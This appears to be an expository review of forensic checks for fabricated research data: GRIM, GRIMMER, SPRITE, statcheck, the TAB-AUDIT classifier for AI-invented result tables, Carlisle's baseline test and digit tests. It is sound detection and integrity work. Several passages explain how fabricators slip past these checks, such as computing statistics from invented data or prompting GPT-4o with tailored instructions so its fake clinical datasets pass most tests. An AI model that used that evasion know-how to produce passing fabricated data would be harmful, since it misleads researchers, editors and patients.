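GRIMMER extends the idea to standard deviations. Anaya discovered it by having a computer list the variances (squared standard deviations) that whole-number data can produce, and noticing that their decimals repeat in a fixed pattern for each sample size. Allard later showed in a blog post that a little algebra gives a simpler version. If x stands for each person's rating and SD for the standard deviation, then

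Σx² = (N − 1) × SD² + N × mean².

The ratings are whole numbers, so the sum of their squares must be a whole number too. The sum of the ratings and the sum of their squares must also be both even or both odd, because squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even.

Allard's example comes from "pizzagate", the investigation of articles by the food researcher Brian Wansink. Eighteen people rated how guilty they felt about how much they had eaten. The reported mean was 3.44 and the standard deviation was 2.47. The mean passes GRIM, because 62/18 rounds to 3.44. A standard deviation that rounds to 2.47 lies between 2.465 and 2.475, which puts the sum of the squared ratings between 316.9 and 317.7, so it must be 317. But a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so ratings that add up to 62 must have an even sum of squares. No eighteen whole-number ratings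 can therefore have this mean and this standard deviation. The nearest possible standard deviations are 2.45 and 2.48.

Allard also ran both tests on every combination of mean, standard deviation and sample size within a certain range, about 11 million in all, with samples of 5 to 50 people. GRIM ruled out 76% of them and GRIMMER another 12%, or about half of those that had passed GRIM. The combinations were not results from published papers, so the percentages indicate how often the tests would catch numbers picked at random. GRIMMER exposed many impossible results in the Wansink case, but there seems to be no survey of how often ordinary papers fail it. Like GRIM, GRIMMER works best on small samples and on figures with many decimals. It also works better when the standard deviation is small.

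A result can pass both tests and still be very odd. SPRITE, which Heathers, Brown, Anaya and a colleague developed, reconstructs datasets that could have produced a reported mean and standard deviation. It starts with any set of ratings that has the reported mean, then repeatedly raises one rating and lowers another by the same amount, which leaves the mean unchanged, until the standard deviation also matches. Running it many times from different starting points produces a set of possible datasets for the investigator to examine.

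Suppose a paper reports that 20 people answered on a scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 1.57. Both figures pass GRIM and GRIMMER, but the only answers that fit them are eighteen 1s, one 5 and one 7. This would be believable if the question was about a rare symptom, but strange if it was about something on which people usually disagree. With the same mean, a standard deviation of 1.61 would also pass GRIM and Allard's version of GRIMMER, even though no 20 answers between 1 and 7 could produce it, because neither test takes the ends of the scale into account.

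SPRITE may not find every possible dataset, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A newer method called CLOSURE, described on RDocumentation's *unsum* page, lists every dataset that fits but needs much more computing. If any dataset fits, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the reconstructed data are plausible.

### Recalculated p-values

Psychologists often report a statistical test as a short string such as "t(12) = 2.3, p < .05". The 12 is the degrees of freedom, which depends mainly on the sample size, and 2.3 is the test statistic. Together they determine the p-value, so a reader can recalculate it and compare it with the reported value. The free program *statcheck* does this automatically (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020).

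*statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) gives some examples of strings that statcheck handles correctly. The string above has a p-value of 0.040, so it is consistent. For "F(1,23) = 4.5, p = .23", the p-value should be 0.045. Statcheck marks this as a decision error, because the reported p-value is nonsignificant and the correct one is significant. For "r(12) = .34, p = .56", the p-value should be 0.23. This is also an error, but the result is nonsignificant either way.

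Michèle Nuijten, who created statcheck with Sacha Epskamp, reports that about half of psychology articles contain at least one p-value that doesn't match its test statistic. In one in eight articles, the mismatch may change the statistical conclusion.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust statcheck. *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), by Nuijten and several colleagues, reports a sensitivity between 85.3% and 100% and a specificity between 96.0% and 100%, depending on the settings and assumptions. These figures cover inconsistencies of any cause, so they don't measure how well statcheck detects fabricated results.

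Schmidt (2016) had already objected that statcheck cannot handle corrected p-values. Suppose a researcher runs five tests on the same data and multiplies each p-value by five to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. If a test statistic gives a p-value of 0.01, the researcher reports 0.05. Statcheck would flag this result, but would pass a less careful researcher's uncorrected 0.01. The 2017 study found that corrections were more common in psychology than Nuijten's team had estimated. It also found many inconsistencies among results with one kind of correction, but concluded that corrections were not the reason for the high error rates in the literature.

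According to Böschen, Schmidt then reanalysed the results of the 2017 study and calculated a sensitivity of 52%. The difference probably comes from results that statcheck doesn't read. A program that reads half of a paper's results and finds every error in them has a sensitivity of 100% if errors in the unread half are excluded, and about 50% if they are counted.

Böschen tried the program on 187 short strings and found many that it could not read. It skips a result if the author uses a semicolon instead of a comma, puts the degrees of freedom in square brackets, or inserts an effect size before the p-value. It also misses most results in tables. It misreads other strings. When Böschen gave it 52 results, each labelled with a different upper- or lower-case letter, it read 46 and treated 43 of those as chi-squared tests. The program could therefore wrongly flag a paper that uses R² to report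 how well a model fits.

Böschen wrote these strings to test statcheck, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does in real papers. Böschen also created a competing tool, get.stats, and Nuijten has an obvious interest in statcheck, but their findings are compatible. When statcheck reads a result correctly, its check is usually right. However, it misses many results, particularly in fields that don't follow the reporting style of the American Psychological Association, so a paper may have no flags because the program couldn't read its results.

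### Honest mistakes

A failed check is much better evidence of a mistake than of fraud. The "impossible" mean of 3.47 becomes possible if one of the 20 people skipped the question (66/19 rounds to 3.47) or if each person's score is the average of three ratings (208/60 rounds to 3.47). In either case the data are genuine but badly described. Anaya lists typing errors, rounding errors, larger statistical mistakes and fraud as other causes of failure.

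Statcheck has similar problems. The guide *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do* points out that the program detects a conflict between numbers but can't identify which one is wrong, so it flags a correct p-value if the author mistyped the test statistic. Statcheck also wrongly flags some one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. If the effect goes the other way, the correct p-value is 1 − p/2, where p is the two-tailed value, and the program doesn't account for this.

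Brown and Heathers requested the data behind 21 of the articles that failed the GRIM test. They received nine datasets and found at least one reporting error in every case. Three of the articles needed extensive corrections. GRIM had therefore flagged real errors in all nine, but this doesn't show that any of the researchers had cheated. Researchers with something to hide may also have been less likely to reply.

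Because honest mistakes are so common, the checks make poor fraud detectors. Take the higher of Crone's two figures for psychology, 1.9% of articles with fabricated data, and suppose that statcheck finds an inconsistency in every fabricated article and in half of the genuine ones. The positive predictive value is then

0.019 / (0.019 + 0.5 × 0.981) = 0.037,

so fewer than 4% of the flagged articles would be fabricated. In reality the figure would be lower, because many fabricated articles contain no inconsistency.

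More failures are somewhat stronger evidence. One impossible mean may be a typing error, but if most of the means in a paper are impossible, the explanation has to cover all of them. That explanation can still be innocent, since one wrong sample size may cause every mean in a table to fail.

### Fabricators who invent the data first

GRIM, GRIMMER and SPRITE can only show whether some set of data could have produced the reported numbers. If a fabricator makes up 20 ratings and has a computer calculate their mean and standard deviation, the numbers must pass, because those ratings did produce them. A p-value that software calculates from made-up data will also pass a consistency check, as long as the fabricator copies it correctly.

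While testing GRIMMER for false alarms, Allard unintentionally showed that invented data can pass it. A program drew 100,000 samples of random whole numbers from 1 to 7, calculated their means and standard deviations, and ran GRIMMER on the results. All 100,000 passed. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that GRIM, SPRITE and statcheck will likewise not detect plausible invented patient data in clinical trials if the fabricator calculates the statistics correctly.

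This adaptation removes every contradiction that the exact checks look for, and it takes almost no effort because ordinary statistics software does the arithmetic. The main drawback for the fabricator is that an editor may ask to see the invented dataset, and tests that need raw data can detect other signs of fabrication.

Fabricators can also run the checks themselves, because statcheck is a free web app. Böschen cites a 2023 study in which reporting errors became less common at journals that had made statcheck part of peer review. This is the intended effect for honest authors. But as more journals use such a tool, the remaining errors are more likely to come from people who didn't run it, and a determined fabricator probably did. Mo and colleagues expect any single check to become less effective over time for this reason.

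For several years, AI systems have been able to invent a dataset and then calculate results from it. Pesquisa FAPESP reported in 2023 that a group led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare had used GPT-4 and its data-analysis tool to fabricate a trial of two types of corneal transplant. The group asked for a difference between the treatments, and the model produced records for 300 fictional patients that showed one. Any averages that software calculated from those records would pass an exact check.

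A language model can also write a paper's numbers directly, without any dataset. If it chose decimals at random, 80% of its means for samples of 20 people would fail GRIM, as would a human fabricator's. Models may do better by imitating real papers, or worse if they favour certain digits. There seems to be no published test of how often the numbers that current models write would pass GRIM, GRIMMER or statcheck. The closest evidence is a study that looked for statistical differences between invented and genuine tables rather than for outright contradictions.

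### Detecting invented result tables

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) trained a classifier to recognise experimental papers in natural language processing whose result tables an AI had made up. Experimental papers in this field mostly present their evidence in tables that compare the scores of several systems. GRIM is of little use on such scores because they are seldom averages of a few whole numbers.

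To build the benchmark, Huang and colleagues collected preprints posted within the previous month and grouped them by topic. They gave the abstracts of related papers to a language model and told it to write a complete new paper with results. The model ran no experiments, so all the results were invented. The benchmark has 1,173 generated papers and 1,215 human ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 976 of the generated papers, most of which were used to train the classifier. They held out the other 197, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to test whether the method would work on a model whose papers it had not been trained on.

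People find it hard to tell these tables from genuine ones. Three doctoral students in computer science judged 25 genuine and 25 generated tables without the surrounding papers, and their judgements had an AUROC of 0.66. This figure is rough because there were only three readers, and specialists who could read the whole paper might do better.

#### The mismatch between words and numbers

TAB-AUDIT is based on the idea that a language model can easily imitate the wording of a results table but has more trouble with the numbers. Real scores come from experiments, which produce uneven gains and trade-offs. A model that invents scores has to imitate these irregularities without running the experiment.

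To measure this, the method converts each table into two strings. The *skeleton* keeps the title, column headings and row labels but replaces every number with a placeholder. The *digits-only view* keeps just the numbers and separates their digits, so that 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4". A second language model, the observer, which plays no part in writing the papers, calculates how predictable each string is.

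The measure of predictability is perplexity. If a string consists of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, and p is the probability that the observer gives each token after reading the ones before it, then

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 8 means that the observer was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between eight equally likely tokens. The mismatch score compares the two views:

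mismatch = slog(PPL of digits − PPL of skeleton),

where slog(z) = sign(z) × ln(1 + |z|).

The logarithm keeps a few extreme tables from dominating. If the digits have a perplexity of 12 and the skeleton 5, the mismatch is ln(1 + 7), or about 2.08. A high score means the numbers are unusual for a table whose wording is conventional. Comparing the digits with the skeleton of the same table also cancels some irrelevant differences, such as an unfamiliar topic that makes the whole table harder to predict.

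Four features of each table come from the observer: the mismatch and the log perplexities of the skeleton, the digits and the complete table.

#### Features that need no language model

Other features come directly from the table. Some describe its shape, including the number of rows and columns, how much of it is headings, and how many cells contain numbers. Others describe patterns in the numbers. The table below gives averages for some of these features in human papers and in papers by GPT-4o and the smaller open model Llama 3.1.

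| Feature | Human | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% | 21% |
| Rows where one number is the percentage change between two others | 36% | 17% | 15% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% | 56% |
| Numbers equal to the table's most common value | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| Average number of decimals | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

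The invented tables are tidier than human ones, in that their columns tend to rise or fall steadily and their values repeat more often. Human authors more often print a gain next to the two scores it comes from, and they use more decimals. One GPT-4o table that the paper reproduces has two rows, and its "Proposed Framework" beats the baseline on both measures. These are average differences, however, and individual tables vary so much that no single feature could separate the two groups.

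For each feature, TAB-AUDIT takes the median over all the tables in a paper. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then turns these medians into a suspicion score for the paper.

#### Results

Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier should flag about 5% of human papers. The table shows results for the full method and for simpler versions that used only some of the features.

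| Features | Generator tested | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | GPT-4o | 0.987 | 93% | 5.4% |
| All | GPT-5.2 | 0.883 | 22% | 5.4% |
| Table shape only | GPT-4o | 0.963 | 85% | 4.9% |
| Number patterns only | GPT-4o | 0.950 | 70% | 5.4% |
| Mismatch only, best observer | GPT-4o | 0.794 | 21% | 5.4% |

The classifier caught nearly all the invented papers from GPT-4o, the generator it had trained on, but missed almost four in five from GPT-5.2, which is itself no longer a current model. The AUROC of 0.883 is high despite these misses because it averages performance over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag a large share of genuine papers. Keeping false accusations rare requires a strict threshold, and the method lost most of its power there.

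The mismatch is the paper's central idea, but it contributed less than the abstract suggests. On its own it had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the observer. The shape of the tables was far more informative. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier that adds up weighted features, caught 85% of the GPT-4o papers using shape alone and 86% using all the features. This is worrying because a table's shape has little to do with whether its numbers are real. The classifier may mostly have learned to recognize the small tables with a certain layout that the generation procedure produced.

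The extra features also helped little with GPT-5.2, the newer generator. The four features from the observer had an AUROC of 0.881 with the best observer, compared with 0.883 for the full method. The full method caught more papers at the strict threshold, but still only 22%.

Huang and colleagues set the threshold with only 51 human papers, so a 5% false positive rate corresponds to two or three of them. In an additional experiment with a different training setup, one version flagged 90% of the GPT-5.2 papers but also 15% of the human ones.

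Based on the main results, if 1.9% of papers had invented tables, about 25% of flags would be correct for papers by GPT-4o and 7% for papers by GPT-5.2. The 1.9% comes from psychology and may be wrong for computer science, but the comparison shows how much less reliable the flags become when a different model generates the papers.

Huang and colleagues then applied the classifier to 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of a leading conference in the field, and it flagged 17 (1.2%). A false positive rate of 5% would have produced about 73 flags even if every paper were genuine, so the conference papers evidently differ from the human papers in the benchmark. Nobody knows whether any of the 17 contain invented results, and Huang and colleagues say the flags are only a reason to look more closely.

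#### Limits of the benchmark

All the papers come from one field, and a table of patients' symptoms or survey answers looks quite different from a comparison of language systems. The benchmark also contains only human papers, which Huang and colleagues treat as genuine, and AI papers with invented results. It has no papers in which an AI system wrote up a real experiment, and none in which a person made up the numbers. The results therefore can't show whether the classifier detects fabrication or just AI authorship. This distinction will matter more as more researchers let AI systems run experiments and draft the tables.

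Taking the median over a paper's tables also makes it easy to miss a single invented table among several real ones. That could be a serious weakness in detecting planted evidence, because a fabricator may need to change only one key result.

No adversary tried to evade the test, and sensitivity still fell from 93% to 22% with GPT-5.2, which had no instructions to avoid detection. A fabricator who knew about TAB-AUDIT could easily remove the signal from table shape by copying layouts from published papers. The number patterns would take more work to imitate, but simulating an experiment and tabulating its output would probably reproduce many of them. How much sensitivity would remain is unknown.

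### Applying the checks to an evidence pool

The exact checks are strict arithmetic, so they apply to documents in a retrieval collection as well as to journal articles, provided that the documents include the necessary numbers. Most web pages do not include them. Chunking can also separate the numbers required for GRIM, so an operator would do better to run the checks on whole documents before splitting them.

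Statcheck has an advantage here because everything it needs is in one short string, which will usually stay in one chunk. But every character in that string matters, and Böschen notes that converting a PDF to text can delete Greek letters or turn an equals sign into a 5. TAB-AUDIT is even more sensitive to conversion because it needs the table's rows and columns intact, and Huang and colleagues warn that merged cells and complicated layouts could make it less accurate. This assessment is based on how the tools work, as there appear to be no published trials of any of them on a poisoned retrieval collection or training set.

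These checks are useful to an AI system even when they don't catch fraud, because the system shouldn't rely on an impossible mean, whether a typing error or an adversary produced it. It could leave out the figure or warn the user about it. Concentrating on the one article in eight where the error may reverse a result would make more sense than deleting every paper that fails, which would remove about half of the psychology literature for errors that mostly don't affect the conclusions.

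Rewarding papers for passing these checks would be even worse. A ranking system that preferred documents with consistent statistics would place a paper with correct calculations from invented data above an honest paper with a mistyped digit.

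## Checks on raw trial data

A fabricator who invents a dataset and then calculates its averages will pass the checks on reported numbers, but the dataset itself may still look wrong. Randomised trials are well suited to checks on raw data because their design determines what some of the numbers should look like.

### Carlisle's method

In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the treatment and who goes into the control group. Before treatment begins, researchers record *baseline variables* such as age, weight and blood pressure. Any difference between the groups at this stage comes from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large such differences usually are. Much larger differences may mean that the allocation wasn't random or that a number is wrong, while much smaller ones may mean that somebody made up the data.

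John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, built a test on this reasoning. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, describe its steps:

1. Collect the mean, the standard deviation and the number of participants in each group for every continuous baseline variable.
2. Calculate a p-value for the difference between the groups on each variable, by simulation and by one or two standard tests.
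3. Subtract these p-values from 1 and keep the result closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious one.
4. Combine the results for all the variables into a single figure for the trial.

The last step converts each result into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. With k variables,

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k,

and the analyst converts Z back into a combined p-value. A value near 0 means that the groups are very alike, and a value near 1 that they are very different. In honest trials with independent variables, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

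Suppose a trial has five baseline variables, with p-values of 0.90, 0.95, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.97. None is strange by itself, but the z-scores add up to −7.25, so Z is −3.24 and the combined p-value is 0.0006. Only about six honest trials in 10,000 would have groups this similar.

In 2012 Carlisle used an early version on 168 trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. An investigation followed, and journals retracted 172 papers.

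In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 trials from eight journals. By chance, 10% of trials should fall within 0.05 of either end of the scale. Of the 5,015 unretracted trials, 15.2% were this extreme, compared with 43% of the 72 retracted ones. The retracted trials differed as a group but were hard to identify individually. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the test flagged 8 of the retracted trials (11%) and 82 of the others (1.6%). Seven of the eight were Fujii's, so there is little evidence that the test catches other fabricators at this threshold.

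If the sensitivity is 11%, the false positive rate is 1.6% and the base rate is 1.9% (Crone's higher figure for psychology), about 12% of flags would be correct. This estimate is rough because some unretracted trials may contain invented data, and some retractions may have been for inadequate ethical approval.

Carlisle also looked for authors with at least two trials beyond a threshold of 1 in 100. This rule picked out Fujii, Boldt and Reuben, who had all had trials retracted. It also picked out 21 authors of 65 unretracted trials, and the statistics alone can't show how many of those authors had done anything wrong.

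Honest mistakes can produce extreme results. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so in a group of 100 it is a tenth of the standard deviation. An author who mislabels one as the other makes the groups look far more different, or far more alike, than they were. Klang and Olsson tested 568 trials that the medical database PubMed had indexed in less than three weeks of 2022, and 149 (26.2%) had extreme results. Such mislabelling could account for 32 of the 149.

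A normal result doesn't prove that a trial is genuine. Levayer and colleagues found no sign of systematic fraud in trials from spine journals, and concluded that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. A later reassessment, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, objects that published data can reveal errors and improbable patterns, but only an investigation can establish their cause.

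### Correlated baseline variables

The calculation above treats baseline variables as independent, but in real patients they are related. For example, heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure, so two groups that happen to match closely on weight will probably match on blood pressure too, and the test will count one coincidence twice.

Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, worked out how much this matters. They use a statistic that looks only for groups that are too alike. Each z-score measures, roughly, how many standard errors apart the groups are on one variable, and the statistic adds up the squares:

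L² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₖ².

In honest trials L² averages k, whether or not the variables are correlated. Correlation makes it vary more, however, so very small values become more common. If every pair of z-scores has the same correlation ρ, L² behaves like

(1 − ρ) × A + (1 + (k − 1)ρ) × B,

where A and B are independent chi-squared quantities with k − 1 and 1 degrees of freedom. With eight variables and a correlation of 0.75, the weights are 0.25 and 6.25. B then supplies 6.25 of the average total of 8, and a single random quantity is often close to zero by luck.

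The table shows how often honest trials would look too balanced if an investigator assumed independence and intended a false positive rate of 5%.

| True correlation | 5 variables | 10 variables | 25 variables | 100 variables |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 18% | 34% | 50% | 60% |

Papers rarely report these correlations. An investigator could cautiously assume that they are perfect, but the test would then flag almost nothing. Proschan and Shaw suggest assuming a correlation of 0.75 between all pairs, which is probably higher than in any real trial. If L² is still improbably small, the investigator should look further. With the raw data, the investigator could calculate the actual correlations and run a much more accurate test.

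One of Fujii's retracted trials shows how much the probability of a small L² depends on assuming that the variables are independent. The trial compared three doses of a sedative in 24 dogs. The average heart rates in the three groups were 141, 143 and 140 beats a minute, and the other seven variables also matched closely. For two of the groups, L² is 0.26, compared with an expected average of 8. The probability of such a small value is about 1 in 100,000 if the variables are independent and 14% if they are perfectly correlated. Even with correlations of 0.9 it is only 0.55%, so Proschan and Shaw consider further investigation justified. But they warn against ever concluding fraud just because L² is improbably small under the assumption of independence.

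Their objection also weakens Klang and Olsson's conclusion that the extreme results indicate problems with randomisation. In the sample of 568 trials, the groups were too alike in 7.9% and too different in 18.3%, where chance would produce 5% of each. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all variables, these shares fell to 3.3% and 13.7%. A moderate correlation could therefore explain all the surplus of trials with overly similar groups, but not all the surplus with overly different groups. The rest may come from reporting errors or faulty allocation as easily as from invented data.

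### What patient spreadsheets reveal

A typical paper reports about five baseline variables, but a trial's spreadsheet has a row for each participant and a column for each measurement. The journal *Anaesthesia* began to request these spreadsheets, and Carlisle examined all 526 trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020 (*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, 2020). Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough to justify retraction.

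| | Spreadsheet supplied | No spreadsheet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| Judged to contain false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged "zombie" | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The 44% overstates how common false data were among all submissions, because the journal at first requested spreadsheets only for suspicious trials. From early 2019 it requested them routinely from seven countries that submitted many papers. The share of all submitted trials that Carlisle judged to contain false data then rose from 4% to 29%. Authors are unlikely to have suddenly become so much less honest, so access to the spreadsheets probably explains most of the rise.

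Carlisle's own baseline test, with a threshold of 0.01 for the combined p-value, would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data. Its sensitivity at that threshold was 16%, and it flagged about 3% of the trials in which Carlisle found nothing false. These figures probably overstate the test's accuracy, because a low p-value often prompted the request for a spreadsheet, and having the spreadsheet made false data easier to find.

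Repetition was a common sign of fabrication. A fabricator who needs hundreds of plausible patients may copy blocks of rows or sequences within a column. To find these copies, Carlisle coloured cells by value and plotted each column in the order the authors had supplied. Carlisle also compared the decimals alone, which could reveal a disguised copy. Resampling the values many times showed how often chance would produce repeats as close as those observed.

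Copying can be hard to see. Copied blocks in one spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns became visible only after Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight. By then the journal had published the paper, which Carlisle had edited through five revisions. In another trial, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision, and the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Three other trials by one team shared some participants, whose ages, heights or weights had changed from one spreadsheet to the next. Carlisle discovered this when looking at all three together.

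Occasionally a problem was visible in the paper itself. One paper reported 32 rates, all with even numerators, such as 26 out of 100 and 66 out of 100. If odd and even numerators were equally likely and the rates were independent, the probability of all 32 being even would be about 1 in 4 billion. Duplicating every participant would produce this pattern.

Carlisle acknowledges that these results depend on one examiner's judgement. Carlisle knew who had written each paper and was more willing to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a bad one before. Nobody has established how many of the judgements were wrong. Mo and colleagues describe the 26% as fabricated, but Carlisle's category also includes trials whose data were false because of incompetence rather than fraud.

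*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024) found that identifying problematic trials often depended on patient data. These data are frequently unavailable after publication, so an AI system that reads published papers will seldom have them. The problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but Bramley could not otherwise reliably distinguish them from the rest.

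### Last digits and leading digits

If a machine counts 4,317 cells in one sample, the 4 may depend on the experiment, but the 7 is effectively random. Across many such counts, each final digit should appear about a tenth of the time. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. The standard test compares the observed number of each digit with the expected number:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

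With ten digits, a value above 16.9 is significant at the 5% level.

Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, used this test on the notebooks of a specialist in a radiation biology laboratory, where Hill also worked. For comparison, they had notebooks from nine colleagues and a few sets of counts from outside laboratories. The specialist had copied 5,155 cell counts from the display of a counting machine. Each final digit should have appeared about 516 times, but 2 appeared 730 times and 4 only 335 times, which gives a χ² of 456. The colleagues' 2,942 counts from the same machine had a χ² of 16.0, just within the normal range. The last two digits also matched in 12.3% of the specialist's counts, compared with 9.9% of the colleagues' and an expected 10%.

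Pitt and Hill devised another test for cell colony counts, which the researchers recorded in sets of three and then averaged. The easiest way to fake a desired average is to use it as one count, then add a number to it for the second and subtract a similar number for the third. One entry in the specialist's notebook reads 93, 100 and 86, with an average of 93. The rounded average appeared among the three counts in 690 of the specialist's 1,343 sets, while the statistical model predicted about 220. It appeared in 109 of the colleagues' 572 sets, and the model predicted 108.

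This is unusually strong evidence because colleagues with the same equipment produced normal results. But it is one case, chosen because the specialist was already under suspicion, so it doesn't provide an error rate for the tests. Pitt and Hill also stress that investigators must first use a model, a simulation or undisputed data to show that the final digits of the kind of data being tested should be uniform. Real blood pressure readings will fail the test if a nurse rounded them to the nearest 5.

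Benford's law describes a pattern in which small leading digits are more common than large ones. The pattern arises because quantities often grow or vary in proportion to their size. A value has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000, but grow by only 12.5% to get from 8,000 to 9,000. Most patient measurements cover too narrow a range for the law to apply. For instance, nearly all adult heights in centimetres begin with 1. Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025) write in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* that clinical data inconsistent with Benford's law imply fraud. That claim is far too strong.

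#### Fabricated molecular data

Digit patterns can help a classifier even where Benford's law doesn't apply. Bradshaw and Payne (2021), in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, started with measurements of 17,156 genes in each of 100 tumour samples. For each of three fabrication methods, they made 50 fake samples, trained five types of classifier on half of the real and fake samples, and tested them on the other half. They repeated this 50 times with new fakes.

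Some classifiers used the measurements themselves, while others used only 20 numbers per sample, which recorded how often each digit appeared in the first and second decimal places. Bradshaw and Payne used decimal places because scaling had restricted the leading digits. The table gives the range of average accuracy across the five classifiers.

| How they made the fake samples | Using measurements | Using digits |
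|---|---:|---:|
| Random values within each gene's range | 72–98% | 97–100% |
| Each gene's value taken at random from the real samples | 58–74% | 85–99% |
| Copy of a real sample, with every value gradually replaced by an estimate | 66–100% | 96–100% |

Two-thirds of the test samples were real, so a classifier that labeled every sample real would score 67%. When the fakes consisted of real values, classifiers that used the measurements scored little better than that. Classifiers that used the digits did much better, perhaps because mixing values from many patients makes each fake too typical. Real samples varied more in their digit frequencies than the fakes did. When the fakes consisted of estimated values, the best classifiers stayed above 95% accuracy until they had fewer than 20 measurements.

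These are among the best detection rates for any forensic test, but the conditions were favourable. The classifiers had trained on real samples from the same project and on fakes made by the same method as those in the test. Missing data and inconsistent formats prevented Bradshaw and Payne from trying the approach on retracted papers. Its performance on a new dataset or an unfamiliar method of fabrication is therefore unknown.

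### Relationships between variables

Companies that run trials in many hospitals already look for missing or unusual correlations between variables. According to Fronc and colleagues, monitors compare each hospital's correlations with the other hospitals' and look for repeated measurements that vary too little.

They can also check individual patients with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how unusual a combination of values is. For two measurements with correlation r, where a patient is a and b standard deviations from the two averages, the squared distance is

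D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose the correlation between two measurements is 0.8. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 2.5, which is ordinary. A patient who is 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other has a D² of 22.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

Such flags need a lot of follow-up. One set of distance measures in the review left between 5% and 22.5% of patients for investigators to examine. Mo and colleagues also point out that investigators cannot compare hospitals if a trial has only one. All the problematic trials in Bramley's study were single-hospital trials. For such trials, investigators need genuine data on similar patients from elsewhere.

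### Datasets generated by language models

The 2023 eye-surgery dataset from GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what an early model got wrong. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, specialists who examined it for the journal *Nature* found names that didn't match the patients' sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between measurements before and after surgery.

Matthias Wjst obtained the same dataset and, in the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, reported further flaws. No values were missing, many patients were exactly 17 years old, and surgeons had apparently performed routine operations at weekends. Wjst thought the correlations looked plausible overall and did not expect vision before and after surgery to be strongly related, so the examiners disagreed about whether a weak correlation was a flaw. He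 noted that a genuine clinical dataset would have been very helpful for comparison.

Wjst later joined the team that had made the dataset to test what happens when a fabricator knows about such checks. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate 12 datasets for fictional eye studies and ran 304 tests on them, of which 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication. All 12 datasets had mismatched names, weekend visits and very weak correlations. The team then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions based on these results and generated 12 more datasets. This time, 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

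Writing the instructions took expertise, but a fabricator would need to write them only once. Suspicious distributions and other problems remained in some of the new datasets. Tests that a fabricator can anticipate with a simple rule, such as checks for weekend visits, are therefore likely to lose their value first. The study used only fabricated datasets, so it gives no false positive rate.

Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, tested three newer models for a legitimate use, producing practice data for researchers who cannot share patient records. From the records of 1,000 patients with hip fractures, they calculated the average, spread and range of each continuous variable and the proportions in each category. They gave each model these figures, but not the real correlations, and asked for 1,000 artificial patients with clinically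 plausible relationships between the variables.

| | Real data | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical error in the averages, in standard deviations | – | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Correlation of amount of rehabilitation with length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Correlation of days until rehabilitation with days until surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |
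| Correlation of daily functioning at admission and discharge | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| R² for predicting real patients' functioning at discharge | 0.262 | 0.167 | −0.080 | 0.146 |

Gemini's averages were almost perfect, while GPT's were noticeably off for some variables. Even when the average and spread matched the real data, the distribution could still be wrong. For functioning at admission, Gemini reproduced both exactly, but half of its patients scored 0, while the real median was 5.

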